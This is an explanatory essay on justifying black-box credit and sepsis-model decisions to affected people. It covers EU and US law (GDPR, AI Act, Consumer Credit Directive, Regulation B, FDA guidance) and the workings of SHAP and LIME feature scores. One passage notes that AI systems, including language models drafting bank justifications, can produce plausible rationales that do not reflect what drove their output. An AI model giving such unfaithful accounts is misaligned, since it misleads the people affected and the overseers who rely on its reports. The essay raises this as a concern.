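# How clinicians and credit officers can justify black-box decisions to the people affected

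## Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Hospitals use machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from records of past cases, to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. Lenders use them to estimate who will fail to repay. Usually a clinician or credit officer sees the model's output, makes the decision, and then has to answer to the person it affects. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot follow how they get from input to output, because the calculation is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. In many situations the law entitles the affected person to some kind of answer. It is harder to say what would make the answer a good one, partly because "why?" can be a question about the model or about the decision.

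### Two cases

Both cases are invented. A 58-year-old woman is in hospital after a hip operation. At two in the morning, the ward's monitoring system flags her as being at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the doctor on duty starts her on antibiotics. She wakes up attached to a drip and asks him why.

A self-employed courier asks his bank for a 12,000-euro loan to replace his van. The bank's scoring system puts his probability of default above the bank's cut-off and recommends refusal. The credit officer turns him down, and he asks her why.

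The doctor could reply by listing the inputs that raised the score. That would be an explanation, which is an account of how a model produced a particular output. Or he could reply that she had a fever and falling blood pressure, and that a day of unnecessary antibiotics does less harm than a day's delay in treating sepsis. He would then be giving a justification, meaning the reasons a decision was right to take, offered to someone entitled to question it.

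Researchers have distinguished explanation from justification for decades. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, traces the distinction to XPLAIN, a 1983 program that justified its recommendations from background knowledge. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) defines explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it, and notes that the two may coincide. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reserves "justification" for the question of whether an institution should use the model for anyone at all. The narrower sense, justifying an individual decision, matters more here because the courier is asking about his own refusal.

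Suppose the doctor's screen shows that the input contributing most to the sepsis score was the hour when a nurse sent a blood sample to the laboratory. In the hospital's past records, night-time samples came mostly from patients the staff were already worried about, so the model learned to treat the hour as a warning sign. This time, the sample was sent at night only because the ward was running late. The explanation has high faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the output, but it gives the doctor no reason to treat this woman. Similarly, if the bank's score depended heavily on the courier's e-mail provider, the officer could report that accurately but still could not defend the refusal.

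The faithful explanation was still useful because it exposed the problem, whereas a less faithful one that listed temperature and pulse would have reassured everybody.

The doctor and the credit officer can also justify their decisions without knowing how the model reached its output. The doctor examines the patient, finds fever and low blood pressure, orders a test that supports the suspicion, and treats. The officer works out that after rent, existing debts and the new instalment, the courier would have 320 euros a month to live on, below the 450 minimum in the bank's lending policy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes real systems that work this way. One sepsis tool proposes hypotheses and further tests without giving a verdict, so clinicians can explain the diagnosis entirely from tests they already know how to read. At a health insurer, a model pays out the claims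 that score well and passes the rest to employees who assess them without AI assistance, so a person can give the reasons for every rejection.

All this depends on the professional having looked at the case. If the doctor starts antibiotics solely because the flag appeared, and the flag is wrong, that is overreliance, which means following a recommendation when it is wrong. He then has nothing to tell the patient except that the system is usually right. Some philosophers think tested accuracy is enough, though they argue this mostly about medicine. But even a correct risk estimate doesn't settle what to do for a particular patient. Holm (2023) points out in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that the decision also requires premises about what that patient values, which no statistical output contains. Likewise, a probability of default doesn't determine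 whether to refuse a loan until somebody at the bank has chosen a cut-off.

### What the person asking may want

An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. The simplest purpose is to understand what happened. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) rewrite the explanation of a refused loan for different readers. The developer's version gives the weight of each input, while the applicant's cites a missed card payment and an income below the required threshold. They note that even the applicant's version may fail to persuade, since the applicant does not know who set the threshold or why. So the professional has to understand the explanation well enough to put it into ordinary words and to expect such questions.

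Some people mainly want to check the facts behind a decision. A patient may never have had the diabetes listed in her file, or a credit applicant may find a default that belongs to his brother. The professional has to show them which data the system used, and needs the authority to correct errors and rerun the assessment. A black-box model hardly prevents this, because its inputs can be checked even when its calculation is hidden.

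Contesting the decision requires more. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the outcome. The burden of finding the error falls on the affected person, who typically faces an institution with little interest in helping. Huang and Grote do not address decisions in which a human has the final say, as in both cases above, because they think these need a separate paper. In such a case, the courier would have to know both what the model produced and how the officer used it, because she may have misused a sound recommendation or made up for a poor one. When a person objects to the reasoning rather than the data, Buijsman sees no substitute for reasons. A person can agree with every fact in the file and still think that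 the conclusion does not follow. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise write that contestation requires transparency of rationale as well as transparency of the system. The professional therefore has to commit to reasons specific enough that they could be shown to be wrong, and tell the affected person where to send an objection.

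The affected person may also want recourse, which is something they can actually do to get a different decision next time, such as clearing one debt before applying again. Seeking recourse takes for granted that the first decision was acceptable, whereas contesting challenges it. Huang and Grote use the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant, to show why a single answer rarely covers both. It may be true that he would have got the job with one more year of experience, and also true that he would have got it had he been white. The first fact is useful for recourse because it concerns something he can change. The second gives him grounds for complaint, which tend to concern things a person cannot change, such as race or age. An officer who offers only helpful advice may therefore steer the courier away from an objection he was entitled to make. The advice also has to work, and a change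 that would flip the model's output may be out of his reach or may disturb something else in his finances. The problem is worse in the hospital, where changing an input may lower the patient's score without lowering her risk of sepsis.

The last purpose does not depend on any practical gain. Müller (2025) observes in *Deep opacity and AI* that people who ask "why?" about a rejected credit card want reasons, not only causes. Buijsman collects several arguments that institutions owe people such reasons: people need them to speak up for their own interests and steer their own lives, and those who hold power over others have to account for it. On this view, a hearing matters even when it is not needed to reach the right result. This mostly places demands on the conduct of the doctor or credit officer, who has to present the decision as their own and listen with a willingness to change it.

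Justifying each decision takes time, which institutions are tempted to save. Tajouri and colleagues studied admission to French universities, where a single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 appeals against rejection a year. Rejected candidates very often get standardised text in reply.

Not everyone accepts a right to have automated decisions explained. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral motives behind the demand for explanations call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Both objections concern explanations of the system, so they have much less force against asking the officer for her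 own reasons, which requires extracting nothing from the model.

### Górski's case for justifiable AI

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) builds a legal argument on this distinction, using two terms from the philosophy of science. The "context of discovery" is how someone arrived at a result, including any hunches and accidents, and the "context of justification" is the set of reasons that person can offer for it afterwards. People expect a judge to give a reasoned judgment, not to disclose which neurons fired or how her mind wandered while she considered the case. Górski argues that technical explanation methods give the refused borrower something like a record of the neurons instead of reasons for the decision.

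His second comparison is with expert witnesses. A Polish court may consult an expert but is not bound by the opinion. Courts rarely depart from such opinions, but they cannot justify a judgment just by stating that an expert has decided. He says a bank that uses a credit score should meet the same expectation. Its justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them with an argument that both the borrower and a supervisory body can follow.

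Górski thinks that without a legal-style justification, disclosure becomes "regulatory fiction". The bank complies on paper by handing over weights, formulas or a note that an AI system took part, but the borrower learns nothing usable. He cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of explanation tools. These findings make it quite credible that raw technical output fails borrowers, since a courier who was refused a loan is unlikely to understand it better than a tax lawyer. They are weaker support for his remedy, because he argues that borrowers would fare better with a legal-style justification but does not test this.

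A serious objection is that a justification that ignores how the model worked may be made up afterwards. Tajouri and colleagues call such a justification strategic, because it replaces the true reasons with ones the listener will accept. Their example is a company whose system rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, which sounds decent but may conceal discrimination. A model can also generate a plausible justification that does not reflect what produced its output. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) describes an older system that answers questions about pictures and then generates a sentence to support each answer. The system did not always use the same parts of the picture for the sentence as for the answer. Górski, who suggests that language models could draft justifications for banks, concedes that they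 can present false information as fact.

The comparison with judges supports the reply more than Górski allows. We do not ask what happened in a judge's brain, but if her rulings turned out to vary with the defendant's surname, good written arguments would not justify those rulings. How a decision was reached (the context of discovery) matters whenever it involved something discreditable, and an institution can at least try to check a model for this.

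The reasons given must be good, and they must also be the ones the professional acted on. If the officer would have approved the loan on the courier's budget and refused only because of the score, then the 450-euro minimum is a pretext, even if the policy behind it is sound. If she worked through the budget and would have refused whatever the score, the minimum is her reason. The model's use of e-mail providers did not affect this refusal, though the bank should still want to know about it. It is also common for the budget to leave the decision close and the score to settle it. An honest justification then has to mention the score, and the officer needs an explanation of it that is faithful enough to show that nothing improper decided the outcome.

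### From output to challenge

Whether the courier gets an honest answer depends on the officer's good faith and on the steps that lead up to their conversation. First, the model produces an output, which may come with a more or less faithful explanation. The officer then forms her own judgement, or fails to. Her room to do so depends on the procedure of the deployer (the bank or hospital that uses the system, as distinct from the provider that built it). That procedure determines whether she has ten minutes or one for each file, whether she may depart from the recommendation, and whether anyone expects her to open the explanation. Next, what the system received and returned is recorded, along with what she did with it. She then talks to the courier, who may go on to challenge the refusal.

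A fault early in this chain often stays hidden until the end. Suppose the courier complains five months later, after the bank has replaced the model and the officer has moved to another branch. If the file contains her budget calculation, the data the system used and her reasons for agreeing with the recommendation, a reviewer can check each of them against what he says. A score and a signature alone would show only that the bank refused him.

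## What the law requires for professionals and for the people affected

The law sets separate duties to inform professionals and the people affected by their decisions. The provider of a black-box model is mainly responsible for giving professionals enough information to judge its recommendations. The deployer usually owes the affected person an explanation of their own case. Meeting one duty doesn't ensure that the other is met. For example, a bank may have excellent documentation of its scoring model and still send a loan applicant a form letter that doesn't explain the decision.

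### What the professional must be given

The heaviest duties in the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and medical software that needs certification from an outside body before sale. Under Article 13, the provider must design such a system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain an output.

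Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a human can oversee it. The doctor or credit officer must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article entitles the officer to a faithful account of each score. Because of the words "where applicable", the provider of a system with no explanation feature doesn't have to describe one. The articles don't help the courier either. Górski leaves them out of his analysis of credit refusals because they regulate dealings between provider and deployer.

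The two articles do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* places creditworthiness assessment under the 2027 date and medical devices under the 2028 one, and attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines. The Act's record-keeping duties for these systems were postponed to the same dates. The duties for medical devices may also be reduced, because the European Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law already offers equivalent protection and the Act's requirements can be set aside.

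American law addresses the clinician's understanding indirectly, through the definition of a medical device. Since 2016, a federal statute has excluded decision-support software from that definition if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support or offer recommendations to health professionals. Its developer must also intend those professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

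This test gives developers a way to keep their software outside device regulation, but it gives clinicians no right to an explanation. Software that fails the test can still reach hospitals under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the FDA's current reading of the test. It is non-binding guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version three weeks old. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's intended use and required inputs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and summarising the data and the clinical results. The output should also show the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA makes no allowance for complex or proprietary software.

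In one of the agency's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its label states the purpose, the users and the patient population. The program still fails the requirement because the clinician cannot tell which items from the record it used, whether its developers kept training and validation data apart, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Only the last of these gaps concerns how the model reached its output. The other two leave the clinician unable to judge whether the tool works for patients like theirs.

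The FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and that it still has not defined "time-critical". Even so, some cases are clear. The FDA may not regulate a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from smoking status, blood pressure and similar data, but it will regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also lists sepsis alarms as devices.

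For the doctor at two in the morning, American regulation relies on oversight of the product instead of his review of how it reached its output. That is defensible as safety policy, since he shouldn't be studying validation data while a patient's blood pressure falls. But it doesn't help him answer her question.

### When a score counts as a decision

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter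 conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also gives people a right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the body that decides why and how to process someone's data, must provide it. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to provide such information without being asked.

Much depends on the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Without this rule, the agency could have declined to explain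 its scores on the grounds that it made no decisions, leaving applicants with a lender that could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The courier's bank calculates its own scores, so his rights depend more directly on whether the officer had a real part in the decision. In joint guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities do not count it as human involvement when someone routinely applies the output without any actual influence on the result. If the officer merely confirms the recommendation on her screen, Article 22 applies and the courier can ask how the score came about. If she works through his budget and decides for herself, the decision is no longer solely automated, and he may lose his GDPR right to an explanation of the score. His legal claim to an explanation is therefore strongest when nobody at the bank can justify the refusal. An officer who has judged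 the case herself can give him her own reasons, but Article 22 does not oblige her to.

The hospital patient will usually fall outside Article 22 too, provided the doctor examined her. If he acted on the flag alone, her lawyer could try to extend the SCHUFA reasoning to the flag, though that judgment concerned credit and contracts. In either case, she can obtain the personal data the system used.

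In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception could then apply even where a human could have made the same decision. The separate Omnibus of July 2026 amends the AI Act and regulations on aviation and machinery but does not change Article 22. The current wording stays in force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the Commission's proposal.

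### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian phone operator refused a contract worth 10 euros a month to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given her an automated rating of insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company argued trade secrecy and lost in 2019. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined, reasoning that the company had already met its obligation, although it had told CK nothing new.

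The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing. Yet according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not afford to pay 10 euros a month.

A Viennese court asked an expert what information CK needed. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure EU law required.

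In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The court reasoned that the right exists so that people can put their view and contest an automated decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must therefore describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data the controller used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the controller used the data.

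A formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because none of them is concise and intelligible enough. Much of the expert's list would therefore not be an adequate answer to CK. Nor can a lender refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its model is too complex. The CJEU suggested that the Viennese court might find it sufficient to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is a counterfactual, meaning that it describes what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. The CJEU did not require this kind of statement or say that it would always be enough.

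The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet must explain the profiling that led to the refusal, including why its result differed from the favourable score the company sent to CK. The judgment is weaker on how CK could detect a false explanation. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must let her check its accuracy. The CJEU answered more narrowly that another part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data. She might therefore accept a neat but untrue counterfactual, though a regulator or court could still uncover it.

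The judgment is firmer on trade secrets. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule.

All of this concerns explanation. The CJEU did not ask whether anyone had a good reason to deny CK a 10-euro contract.

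### European credit refusals from November 2026

National rules implementing the revised Consumer Credit Directive apply from 20 November 2026. Górski treats the directive's Article 18(8) as the central provision on explaining credit scores. Under this article, consumers can obtain human intervention from the lender when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. Consumers can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

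Because of the word "involves", a lender cannot escape the duty by putting an officer between the score and the refusal. The same article also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A bank whose model relied on applicants' e-mail providers would struggle to show that this information meets the requirement, so the Directive governs what information a lender may use as well as what it must tell people.

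The Directive does not cover the courier, however, because it defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade, business or profession, and he wants the money for his delivery van. It does not cover mortgages either.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 could fill part of this gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", even if a human was involved in the decision. The main elements of a decision include more than the workings of the model, so the wording gives some support to Górski's view that an explanation should include a justification.

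Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Omnibus kept this as the Act's general starting date. In Osborne Clarke's text of Article 113, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right applies only where there is a high-risk system, and Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed part, so no credit model legally counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

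The transitional rule in Article 111(2) also supports using December 2027 as the working date for Article 86. Under that rule, the Act binds operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. A court could still decide that Article 86 applies earlier, because Annex III already lists the relevant uses and the legislators could have postponed Article 86 along with the rest, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the transitional rule. Even after December 2027, a private bank that leaves an older model largely unchanged may have no duties under Article 86. Operators of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some hospitals, must comply by August 2030 whether or not the systems change.

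Whether the article covers credit at all is also disputed. Under Article 86(3), it applies only to the extent that EU law does not otherwise provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides for explanations. This is largely convincing for an ordinary consumer loan but goes too far for credit in general, since "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 is excluded only where another right actually exists. The courier has no right under the Directive, and he may have none under the GDPR if the officer really made the decision. Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, whether or not they are consumers, so Article 86 would still matter in a case like his. Even a consumer might invoke it for parts of a refusal unrelated to creditworthiness, such as a bank's policy against certain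 kinds of loan.

Most medical AI falls outside Article 86 for a different reason. The article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, while diagnostic software is normally classed as high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and pricing life and health insurance. An emergency patient ranked low in the queue by such a system could therefore have a right to an explanation, but the woman on the ward with a sepsis alert probably would not.

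### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have owed applicants reasons for much longer. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a completed application must send an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice must either state the reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Act also covers business credit, so an American courier could obtain reasons for a refused van loan, though he might have to ask.

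Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons given for a refusal must reflect how the decision was made. If the score alone leads to refusal, the reasons must come from the factors that the model scored. If the application passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses it on her own assessment, the reasons must come from what she reviewed. If the score falls in a middle band and she refuses the application after looking at the file, the notice must draw on both sources.

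The commentary also requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. A lender whose model marked the courier down for his e-mail provider would have to tell him so if that was a principal reason, but this rule would not require it to show that the factor made sense. Regulation B therefore requires lenders to state their true reasons but does fairly little to make them justify those reasons, although discrimination law limits the factors they may use. Lenders commonly produce the reasons by mapping model factors to standard phrases.

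The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to black-box models in two circulars. When it issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, the CFPB announced that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on such models. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms. Ticking a box satisfies the duty only if the reason is specific and reflects a principal ground for the refusal.

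The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* dates the withdrawal to 12 May 2025, when the agency revoked dozens of guidance documents at once. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation and may mean it is less willing to enforce the rules, but it did not amend Regulation B, which contains no exception for complex models. A lender that started sending vague notices because of the withdrawal would be taking a considerable legal risk.

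As the CFPB pointed out, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice from anyone, including landlords, employers and insurers, who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report. The notice identifies the agency that supplied the report, so the applicant can dispute errors there.

### What patients must be told

No comparable rule requires American doctors to send patients the principal reasons for a treatment. Patients' right to an answer comes mainly from the law of informed consent, which developed without AI in mind. Some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* requires doctors to take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives.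 These duties concern the treatment, so they come much closer to requiring doctors to justify it than to requiring them to explain a model.

It is less certain whether a doctor must mention the AI. If an AI alert brought him to the bedside but he found the fever and low blood pressure himself, the alert hardly changes the risks of the antibiotics or the case for giving them. The argument for disclosure is much stronger when the AI's recommendation is his main reason for treatment, because its reliability then matters directly to the patient's choice. He should also answer honestly if the patient asks. In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient who is unable to consent and discuss the treatment with her afterwards.

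Some US states no longer rely on these general tests. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on clinical messages written to patients by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Neither law requires anyone to explain how the system reached its result. Separate laws govern insurers that deny coverage.

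### The duties compared

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Does a human in the loop remove the duty? | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Controller owes the affected person human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Yes, if the human has real influence; under SCHUFA, a score may itself be the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller owes the affected person an intelligible explanation on request | As for Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
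| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender owes the consumer an explanation, a hearing and a review on request | No | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider owes the deployer an interpretable system that people can oversee | No | 2 December 2027 for credit; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer owes the affected person an account of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | No | 2 August 2026 on paper; 2 December 2027 on the better reading |
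| Regulation B, section 1002.9 (US) | Lender owes the applicant specific principal reasons | No, but the officer's own grounds may have to appear | In force; CFPB withdrew its two circulars on 12 May 2025 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | User of a consumer report owes the person notice of adverse action | No | In force |
| Independent-review test for clinical software (US) | Developer gives the clinician the basis for recommendations, as a condition of avoiding device regulation | No; the test presupposes a clinician who decides | Statute of 13 December 2016; current FDA guidance of 29 January 2026 |
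| Informed consent (US and UK) | Clinician owes the patient material information about treatment, which may include the use of AI | No | In force |
| Texas rule on diagnostic AI | Practitioner owes the patient disclosure of its use | No | 1 September 2025 |
| California rule on AI-written clinical messages | Healthcare provider owes the patient a notice | Yes, if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message | 1 January 2025 |

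## What feature scores can and cannot say about one decision

A lender that must give its principal reasons for a refusal first has to find out what drove its model's output. For a black-box model, lenders usually use feature scores, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to one output. Most consumer credit teams compute these scores with a method called SHAP and check them against another, LIME, according to the textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*. In medicine, applications of SHAP and similar methods include intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

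The officer's screen lists the scores item by item, with so many points for a missed payment and so many for a short trading history. The total is reliable, but the individual scores depend on choices she usually cannot see, and she often can't use them to answer the applicant's question.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players achieves together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced SHAP, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the thing to share. The score of input j is

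$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w_S\,\bigl[v(S + j) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad w_S = \frac{s!\,(d-1-s)!}{d!}$$

Here d is the number of inputs, S is any group of them without j, s is the size of that group, and S + j is S with j added. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the others come from a reference case, which is the input or population against which the score measures contributions. The square bracket is the change in that average when j joins the group. The weight w<sub>S</sub> is the probability that the inputs before j are exactly those in S when the inputs join in random order.

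To compute the score for input j, we start from the reference case, switch to the applicant's values one input at a time, and record how much the output changes when we switch j. The score is the average of that change over every possible order of switching the inputs.

SHAP scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output. Inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal scores, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and when models are added together, their scores add too. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties, which gives SHAP much of its authority. But the proof assumes that each group of inputs already has a value, and someone has to choose a reference case to calculate those values.

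### Two factors and one refusal

An invented loan applicant has a short trading history (factor A) and a missed card payment (factor B). The lender's model estimates the risk of default at 10% for someone with neither factor, 20% with A only, 30% with B only and 60% with both. The lender refuses anyone above 25%, so it refuses him. The reference case is an applicant with neither factor.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
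|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 40 points (20% to 60%) |
| B first, then A | 30 points (30% to 60%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
| Average (the score) | 20 points | 30 points |

The two scores add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%. But the officer would be wrong to read each score as the amount by which the risk would fall without that factor. Without the missed payment (B), the model puts the applicant's risk at 20%, so he would have got the loan. Subtracting B's 30 points from 60% instead gives 30%, which would suggest a refusal. Without A, his risk is 30%, so he would still have been refused, even though A accounts for two-fifths of the points.

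The mismatch arises because the factors reinforce each other. A alone adds 10 points, B alone adds 20, and having both adds another 20. The formula splits those last 20 points equally between A and B because a list with one number per input cannot show a joint effect separately.

The scores explain the 60% estimate, but the decision also depends on the 25% cut-off. If the lender refused only people above 35%, the scores would still be 20 and 30, but removing either factor would lead to an approval.

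### A different reference case

The scores change if the same man is compared with an applicant who also has a short trading history. The starting point is then 20% instead of 10%. A scores 0, because the reference case already has it, and B scores 40. The applicant, the model and the refusal are unchanged, but the first account includes two factors and this one includes only the missed payment. If the reference case had only the missed payment, A would score 30 and B would score 0. The officer would then see only the short trading history, even though removing it would not have changed the refusal.

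These accounts are all true, but they make different comparisons. One explains, for example, why this man got a higher risk than someone with neither factor, and another why he got a higher risk than someone with an equally short trading history. *The Explanation Game* (2019) traces differences between Shapley-based methods to the reference cases they use. It recommends that whoever receives the explanation choose the reference case to suit the comparison they want to make.

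SHAP normally compares the applicant with a whole population, such as the cases in the training data, and in effect averages his scores against each member. If half the members had neither factor and half had only A, A would score 10 and B would score 35. If most of the bank's borrowers are employees, the courier's self-employment might get a large score when he is compared with all borrowers but a score near zero when he is compared only with other couriers.

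*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* criticizes most practitioners for never specifying the population used for comparison. An officer who doesn't know that population can tell an applicant "your trading history added 20 points" but can't explain whom the applicant is being compared with.

### How the software arrives at the numbers

Exact calculation is rarely practical. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible groups of inputs, and most models cannot run with some inputs missing. SHAP software therefore estimates the scores, filling the gaps with values from the reference data. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, samples groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that the regression's coefficients match the Shapley values. The textbook chapter recommends about 2,000 sampled groups for 25 inputs and at least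 10,000 for 100, since small samples make the scores unstable. TreeSHAP, a faster version for models made of decision trees, uses the trees' structure instead of sampling groups.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a different method, LIME, which generates variations on one applicant's data and runs the model on each. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the results, usually with only a few inputs, and gives more weight to the variations closest to the real applicant. The coefficients of this simple model are the feature scores. They describe how the original model's output changes as the data varies slightly from that applicant's, and they need not add up to the difference between the applicant's output and that of any reference case.

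In the two-factor example, LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives to dissimilar cases (leaving aside its preference for fewer inputs). If it weights all four combinations equally, it gives A 20 points and B 30, the same as SHAP. If it gives almost no weight to the applicant with neither factor, A gets 30 points and B gets 40. Removing either factor alone would actually lower the risk by that factor's score. But the two scores add up to 70 points, and the simple model behind them puts the risk of someone with neither factor at minus 10%. LIME can therefore be right about small changes to this application and still give an impossible risk for a different applicant.

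The neighbourhood has no standard width. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result. That figure would help an officer, since a LIME chart looks just as tidy when the fit is poor.

### Correlated inputs and causes

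Age and years in employment tend to rise together. When SHAP combines a young applicant's age with an employment record from the reference data, it can produce an impossible profile, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of service. The feature score then partly reflects the model's output for that profile.

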